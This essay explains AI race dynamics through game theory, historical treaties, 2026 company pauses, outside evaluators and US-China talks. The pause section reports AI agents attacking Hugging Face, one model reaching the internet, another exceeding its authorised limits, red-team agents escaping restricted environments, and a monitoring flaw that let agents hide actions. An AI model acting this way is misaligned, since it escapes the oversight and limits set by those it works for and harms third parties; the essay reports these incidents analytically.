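Giving everyone access to the most capable AI would prevent a small group from monopolising it, but some people would use it to do serious harm. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with 1,000. Fear of such attacks could also lead the public to accept tighter central control. Drago and Laine want better defences against attacks before the technology spreads widely, partly to remove this justification for central control.

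Forethought recommends sharing the most powerful capabilities with several independent organisations, but not with everyone. These organisations could watch each other. In the example, five holders carry a far lower risk of catastrophe than 1,000, and are much harder for one person to control than a single holder. This protection disappears if the five collude against everyone else.

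## Why coordination fails

Five organisations that share control of powerful AI could cause a disaster through coordination failure, without colluding. Each might cut its safety tests because it expects the other four to cut theirs, even if all five would prefer that everyone tested properly.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release an AI model. Each can spend months testing its model first or rush the release.

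If A's hasty release has a flaw that helps criminals break into hospital computers, the hospitals suffer losses even though they never dealt with A. These losses are an externality, like those of the distant banks in the chain of defaults. Because they fall on others, A has a reason to test too little even if B doesn't exist, so an externality can do harm without a coordination failure.

A public good is something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. A published method for finding dangerous flaws is an example. If the method costs 3 to develop and is worth 2 each to developers A and B, together they would get 4 in value for spending 3. But whoever paid for it alone would lose 1, so each waits for the other.

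Some coordination failures among companies benefit everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war, in which the companies would earn more if they all stopped, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Rushing AI development is different because the public bears some of the harm.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

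Whether A and B can avoid haste depends on what each gains from it. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's illustrative value to A and the second is its value to B. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care, perhaps because the first release wins most of the customers. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had taken care.

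A promise cannot solve this. Even if A believes B's promise to be careful, A still gains 1 by breaking its own. The developers need enforcement, such as a fine for rushing. A fine of 1.5 cuts the value of rushing from 4 to 2.5 if the other developer is careful, and from 2 to 0.5 if the other rushes. Being careful is then the better choice in both cases, so neither developer has to pay the fine.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone.

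| | B is careful | B is hasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is hasty | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to be careful if B is, perhaps because an accident would turn the public against both companies. But if A expects B to rush, A will rush too, since rushing then gives it a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If both are careful or both rush, neither has a reason to change on its own.

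Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A, and haste is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so care is better whenever p is above one half. An inspector who convinces each developer that the other is probably testing properly can therefore solve the problem without fining anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, haste is worth 1 more than care at every value of p, so assurance alone can't make care the better choice.

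The difference matters most between governments, because no higher authority can fine them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on weapons that choose their own targets. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed put American forces at a disadvantage. If he was right and the adversaries feel the same way, the situation is a stag hunt. But a government that meant to build the weapons anyway would have good reason to say the same thing.

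### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, start from a general version of this calculation. A developer should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the value to it of both developers taking care, b of being the only careful one, c of being the only hasty one, and d of both rushing. This gives five ways to encourage care: increase trust (p), the shared benefits of care (a) or the payoff to a developer whose care the other does not return (b), or reduce the gains from exploiting a careful rival (c) or the value of a race in which everyone rushes (d).

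A small change in payoffs can make coordination easier. If customers pay more for a well-tested model, raising the lone careful developer's payoff in the stag hunt from 1 to 1.5, each developer does better by being careful when it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is above a third, rather than above a half. The same change isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because haste still has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does.

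Repeating the prisoner's dilemma also encourages care. If A rushes while B is careful, A gains an extra 1 in that round. But if B responds by rushing in every later round, A gets 2 instead of 3 in each of them. A therefore does better by staying careful if it expects more than one further round. The threat of retaliation deters rushing, as a fine would. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, since a company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little to fear from retaliation.

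Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because a company can overtake its rival by rushing only a little. AI models often change places in the rankings, so developers have reason to worry about being overtaken.

Industries have sometimes policed themselves. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. It has a better record than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the government regulator, which can punish companies. If so, even the more successful programme relies on outside enforcement.

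All of this assumes that a developer can tell careful work from rushed work. Real companies vary in how careful they are, may be careless without realising it, and cannot always see whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

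Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. A team therefore doesn't mind who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The teams settle on safety levels that none of them would want to change alone. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.3, the runner-up has 1.0, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.7. To beat that, the runner-up must cut its safety below 0.3, which gives it less than a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of getting 0.5, worth 0.3, so it has no reason to cut further.

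If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would gain by taking far weaker precautions and winning. The leader therefore accepts a 40% risk of disaster. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to µ = 2 and shows the probability of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
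| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater hostility raises the risk because losing is worse for a team. This holds in all three columns and for other values of µ. Risk falls as µ rises, because the race then depends more on differences in ability and a team gains little by cutting precautions. When µ is close to 0, winning depends almost entirely on taking fewer precautions than rivals, so the teams take almost none.

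Adding teams makes a race more dangerous if teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, or if they know everyone's. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer when µ is high. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

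Information has a less consistent effect. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because knowledge lets a team take more risks when it is weak or a rival is close behind. But if teams already know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can reduce the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know each other's as well.

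All these results depend on precautions slowing a team down. If testing also made an AI system work better, the pressure to cut it would weaken or disappear. The model also has a single winner and no enforceable agreements. If a team that finished second could still cause a disaster, extra teams would be more dangerous than the table suggests.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models on public tests, and the typical leader on Epoch AI's index stays ahead for only about seven weeks. This looks more like the column in which every team knows the others' capabilities and leads are small. But frequent changes at the top are evidence against a single decisive winner, so the percentages are a poor guide to the risk.

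The model appears to be an argument for secrecy, but developers in a stag hunt need to see that their rivals are being careful. They could reduce this tension between secrecy and openness by letting inspectors examine their precautions while keeping their technical progress secret.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could have no wish to beat each other and still release something dangerous. Suppose ten developers have each built a similar model, and each wants only what is best for the world. Releasing the model would in fact be harmful, and each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

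1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

If 50 developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would release it would be 92%. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back copies that others have already downloaded.

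In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a developer rushes because of what it expects to gain or lose against a rival. Here all ten developers have the same goal and disagree only about the facts, so they need a way to pool their judgements. If they agreed to follow a majority vote, the group would go wrong only if at least six made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than three in a million.

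That tiny figure depends on the errors being independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together 5% of the time, and voting would not reduce the error rate.

Developers who cannot communicate could demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating it. If only one person can act, they should go ahead when their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

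Joseph Rotblat's case shows how the unilateralist's curse can start a race. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but after war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

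The curse can also block good decisions. If ten governments must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails 40% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore protects against reckless action but makes joint restraint harder to agree on.

One forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting without general consent has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards independent action helped them. The objection is also weaker for irreversible releases. Ellsberg's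 leak could not have ended a civilisation, and the good results of acts like it are little evidence about actions that could.

### Do customers and courts already reward safety?

A sceptic could argue that developers gain nothing from haste. Customers avoid unreliable products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators can fine them. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Being first may also bring little benefit, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

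Customers can push developers to fix ordinary faults, because a business will soon replace a model that keeps losing its files. But customers cannot easily judge the chance of a rare disaster, and those who wait to see what goes wrong may learn too late. They also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Askell and colleagues think drug companies most likely keep safety standards high because of a combination of regulation, liability and customer pressure. If so, enforcement works in the drug industry, and AI developers would need something comparable.

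Liability is a limited deterrent because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. It would not spend $100 million on tests that removed the danger, although the expected net benefit to society would be $900 million.

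When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, hardly any regulation dealt specifically with AI. The EU can now fine developers of the most advanced models, which partly fills the gap, but fines can deter only if officials can tell which models are unsafe. Companies may also move to countries with weaker rules.

### Is there really a race?

Some critics think that talk of a race with China creates the danger it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese-American race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

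Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives evidence for this view. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The Chinese government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

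Many of those who promote the story of an AI arms race also profit from it. Transformer recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language has weakened AI regulation in the United States. It quotes Altman asking senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

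In a stag hunt, a false story that governments are racing could become true. Each government would be careful if it expected the other to be, so both could show restraint. But if each constantly hears that the other is racing, its estimate of p, the probability that the other will be careful, may fall below one half. It will then rush too, even though only its expectations have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the story would make no difference because both would rush anyway.

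A little evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects debate in China. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a researcher who attended a meeting in Shanghai that month, reported that a Chinese participant said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's account, and Chinese officials may have had other reasons to resist such rules.

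Those who believe China is racing to build AGI can answer that its public plans would not reveal a secret military programme. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop it. China also has fewer advanced chips, which may explain its modest spending better than a lack of ambition does. The evidence is good enough to reject confident claims that China is already in an all-out race to AGI, but not to rule out that it will join one.

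The critics don't deny that companies are competing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Armstrong and colleagues' model could therefore apply to American developers even if it misdescribes the United States and China. These developers all answer to one government, which could enforce a common standard.

An article in Lawfare objects to calling AI competition a race, because it has no finish line and rivals soon copy each other's advances. A short-lived lead is worth less, which weakens the case for putting winning above everything else. Companies still face pressure to hurry, however, because they can compete indefinitely to stay slightly ahead.

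Even someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others has reason to hesitate before joining a race to build it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this belief makes such a race extremely dangerous. A country that expected to lose might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive military advantage. A government in a hurry would also be more likely to build a system it could not control.

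If the two governments are in a stag hunt, accurate information about China's aims could partly substitute for inspections. With the numbers in the table, raising Washington's estimate of the chance of Chinese restraint from 40% to 60% would make care its better choice. Beijing would need similar evidence about the United States, whose government has declared a race in its own plan.

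## The record of pauses, agreements and treaties

Governments and scientists have held back in competitive fields before, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But AI competitors may hold back only when they lose little by doing so, or when others can catch and punish those who don't. Four earlier attempts at restraint help to test this, because they differed in the number of parties, how much the parties had to give up, how easily compliance could be checked, and the penalties.

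### Four earlier attempts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and CFC production almost stopped. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, which kept the cost down. US officials expected the benefits of deep cuts to exceed the costs for the United States even if it acted alone, because protecting the ozone layer would prevent skin cancer. Members had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. When emissions of one gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

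The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect any country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. The American timetable would have required Soviet leaders to admit inspectors while their rival still had the bomb, and the Soviet timetable would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

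The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapon but provided no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

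In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

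| | Parties | Cost of restraint | Ease of checking | Penalties | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries at first, later all | Low once substitutes existed | Fairly easy: few producers, and the gases show up in the air | Loss of trade in CFCs | Held, with some cheating |
| Baruch Plan | Two that mattered | Very high | Hard without inspectors on site | Severe, with no veto | Never adopted |
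| Biological Weapons Convention | Over 180 countries | Low for most, high in Soviet eyes | Very hard: the same laboratories can make vaccines | A complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Asilomar | A small research field | Months of delay | Fairly easy: researchers knew each other's work | Disapproval, later loss of grants | Held |

The two successes required governments to give up little, while the two failures involved weapons that at least one government badly wanted. But compliance was also easier to check in the successes, so these cases cannot show which factor mattered more. They are also famous cases rather than a random sample. Historians rarely write about weapons that governments never bothered to build, and a treaty can look successful because no defector has come forward to reveal violations.

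### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing because no world government can punish countries that break them. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member gains by leaving, and members are willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

A simplified version of his model shows how difficult this is. Suppose ten identical countries could each restrain a dangerous activity. A country that does so gives up 4.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. No country acts alone, because it would lose 3.5 overall. If all ten act, each gains 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. But a country that leaves gets 9, because it gives up nothing and still benefits from the restraint of the other nine.

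Countries keep leaving until five remain. Each of those five gets 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If one more left, the other four would lose by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would get nothing. All five therefore stay.

The table repeats the calculation with other costs.

| Cost of restraint | Gain to each country if all ten act | Members the treaty can keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
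| 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

In this model, everyone stays in a treaty only when they have little to gain from it. When cooperation would be most valuable, restraint is worthwhile for a few members even if no one else joins, and the others can benefit from it without joining.

A trade penalty can solve the problem. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.75 for each member and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged. Restraint still lowers a country's payoff by 4.5, so a country in the full treaty gets 5.5 by staying and 9 − 6.75 = 2.25 by leaving, and it stays. Once five countries have joined, a sixth gets 1.5 by joining and 1.25 by staying out. It joins, and the other four have even more reason to follow. The penalty makes the problem something like a stag hunt, in which each country wants to cooperate if enough others do.

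Barrett's main example is the Montreal Protocol. Its threat to ban trade in CFCs with outsiders was believable because members lost little by carrying it out, and the ban discouraged producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. The punishments Baruch proposed were much harsher, but carrying them out against the Soviet Union could have meant a war that other governments might not have been willing to fight.

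### Pauses by AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company would therefore not be committed to pausing when competition is closest. The change fits Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which the leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

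Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training later that year, without waiting for each other to agree. In August, after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

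OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws before training resumed.

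Outsiders could verify only part of this. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier that year. They found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

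These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop even when its rivals don't. They are much weaker evidence that one would stop if it stood to lose a lot by doing so. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, less than a quarter of the time that the typical leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index stays ahead. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks being sued and losing customers.

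A calculation with invented numbers shows why a short pause is only weak evidence that AI developers would hold back even if it meant losing their lead. Suppose an observer gives this theory a 50% chance, and thinks a company would pause briefly after a serious incident 80% of the time if the theory is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Seeing such a pause should raise the observer's estimate only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%. Now suppose a leading company stops for six months and lets a rival overtake it, though nothing like this happened in 2026. If that would happen 30% of the time under the theory and 3% of the time otherwise, the estimate should rise from 50% to 91%.

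The pauses are also few and closely related. OpenAI was responsible for most of them, they fell within about three months, and several followed the same incident. Companies have an incentive to publicise a pause but rarely announce a decision to continue training despite a warning, which biases the public record towards restraint. The record may also miss some restraint, because a company may abandon a dangerous project quietly.

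### Letting outsiders check

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, and called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same day to match the commitment on evaluators. This was the easiest of Amodei's proposals for the two companies to adopt, because neither had to slow down.

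Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within five weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff the kind of access its employees have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined deletions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the deleted material.

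Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

Inspections can't reassure rivals that a company is working carefully unless inspectors can publish what they find. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be lenient.

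OpenAI has kept less of its promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible and hoped the programme would lead to fuller access. Altman's pledge carried no penalty for keeping only part of it, and the two companies had not agreed on what counted as a match.

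### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

On 3 December, US administration officials met the companies that signed the AI accord and announced its first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board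 committee review their compliance by then.

The accord has some of the advantages of Asilomar. It has few parties and places a light burden on them, since the published milestones don't require any company to delay a model or train a smaller one. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor or held a board meeting. They will find it much harder to tell whether the controls work, especially if auditors cannot publish their findings.

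The accord's main weakness is its lack of penalties. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and the other companies have not said they would respond. The US government could add penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. That would resemble what happened after Asilomar, when a government agency made funding conditional on following rules that scientists had first accepted voluntarily.

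President Trump has shown little interest in slowing the technology itself. He said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although he also called for watching its "bad elements". His administration could enforce audits and still reject any limit on the pace of development.

### Talks between the United States and China

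American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

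Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for the 27th. It is unclear whether that round took place.

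The incident channel is the most promising part, because each government would usually gain by using it. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want Beijing to know that it had not ordered an attack, and Beijing would want to know before it retaliated. The channel requires little from either government and works even if neither trusts the other's general intentions. But Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same denial.

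The two sides also have to decide when to use it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Before the November talks, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, republished in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that the governments first define a major risk, then settle which events to report, how quickly, and what happens if one government fails to report. The last item would add a penalty, which the agreement has so far lacked.

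After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or decided which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

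Like the Biological Weapons Convention, this promise is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software change could turn the first into the second overnight. The promise is easy to keep in peacetime, when nobody needs to fire within seconds. In a war, a commander who expects the enemy to drop human approval would have a strong reason to drop it first. The promise may still help by giving officers on both sides a rule to cite against hasty automation, but neither government can rely on the other to follow it.

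A broader treaty looks unlikely. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. As with the Baruch Plan, two parties matter most, both consider the technology vital to their security, and each would fear restraining itself first. AI has no equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs, because a government that wants the most capable military AI will not accept a weaker system.

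Withholding advanced chips could in principle serve as a penalty like Montreal's trade ban. A country needs them to train the best models, and the United States and its allies control much of the supply. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to chips on 16 November, three days before the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But these limits are meant to preserve the American lead, and the United States has not offered to lift them in return for Chinese restraint. In Barrett's terms, they penalise China whether or not it cooperates. To give China a reason for restraint, the United States would have to promise it more chips in return for accepting inspections, and would then need a way to keep those chips out of the military programmes that the United States fears.

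## What a tail risk is

Governments also struggle to agree on restraint because it requires sacrifices every year, while the disaster they hope to prevent may not happen for a century, if ever.

A tail risk is the possibility of a very large and very unlikely loss. The name comes from the distribution of losses, which ranks every loss that could occur in a year from smallest to largest and gives the probability of each. Such losses are at the far end of the distribution, called the tail.

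"Tail" refers to a loss's place in the distribution, not its cause. An asteroid impact, a nuclear war and a virus that escapes from a laboratory may all be in the tail, but better telescopes would help only with the asteroid.

### Thin and fat tails

Human height has a thin tail. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the average. If he joined a crowd of 1,000 men, the crowd's average height would rise by about a millimetre. Wealth has a fat tail. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together.

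Deaths in epidemics are distributed more like wealth than like height. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and the four worst epidemics together account for about four fifths.

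A common way to describe a fat tail is a power law:

P(loss > x) is proportional to x^(−a)

A smaller a means a fatter tail. If we divide losses into tenfold bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, the losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below but 10^(−a) times as likely. Each band's expected loss (probability times size) is therefore 10 × 10^(−a) = 10^(1 − a) times that of the band below.

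| a | Chance that a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths reaches 1 million | Expected deaths in each band, compared with the band below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | A tenth |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | About three times as many |

A planner who ignores the very largest disasters makes only a small error when a is 2, but leaves out most of the expected deaths when a is 0.5.

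Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics corresponds to an a of about 0.6. Their earlier study of 565 armed conflicts, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), found about 0.65 for wars. Taken literally, any a of 1 or less implies an infinite average, since the bands never stop adding to it. But an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. After allowing for that limit, they put the average at about 7 million deaths.

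Epidemics have such fat tails partly because they grow by multiplication. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that total deaths can have a fat tail even when the growth rate has a thin one. Suppose an outbreak has a one-in-three chance of dying out each week and otherwise doubles. Its chance of reaching ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth, is (2/3)^10 = 1.7%, and its size follows a power law with a tail exponent *a* of about 0.6. If health officials raise the weekly chance of stopping it to one half, the exponent rises to 1 and the chance of thousandfold growth falls to 0.1%.

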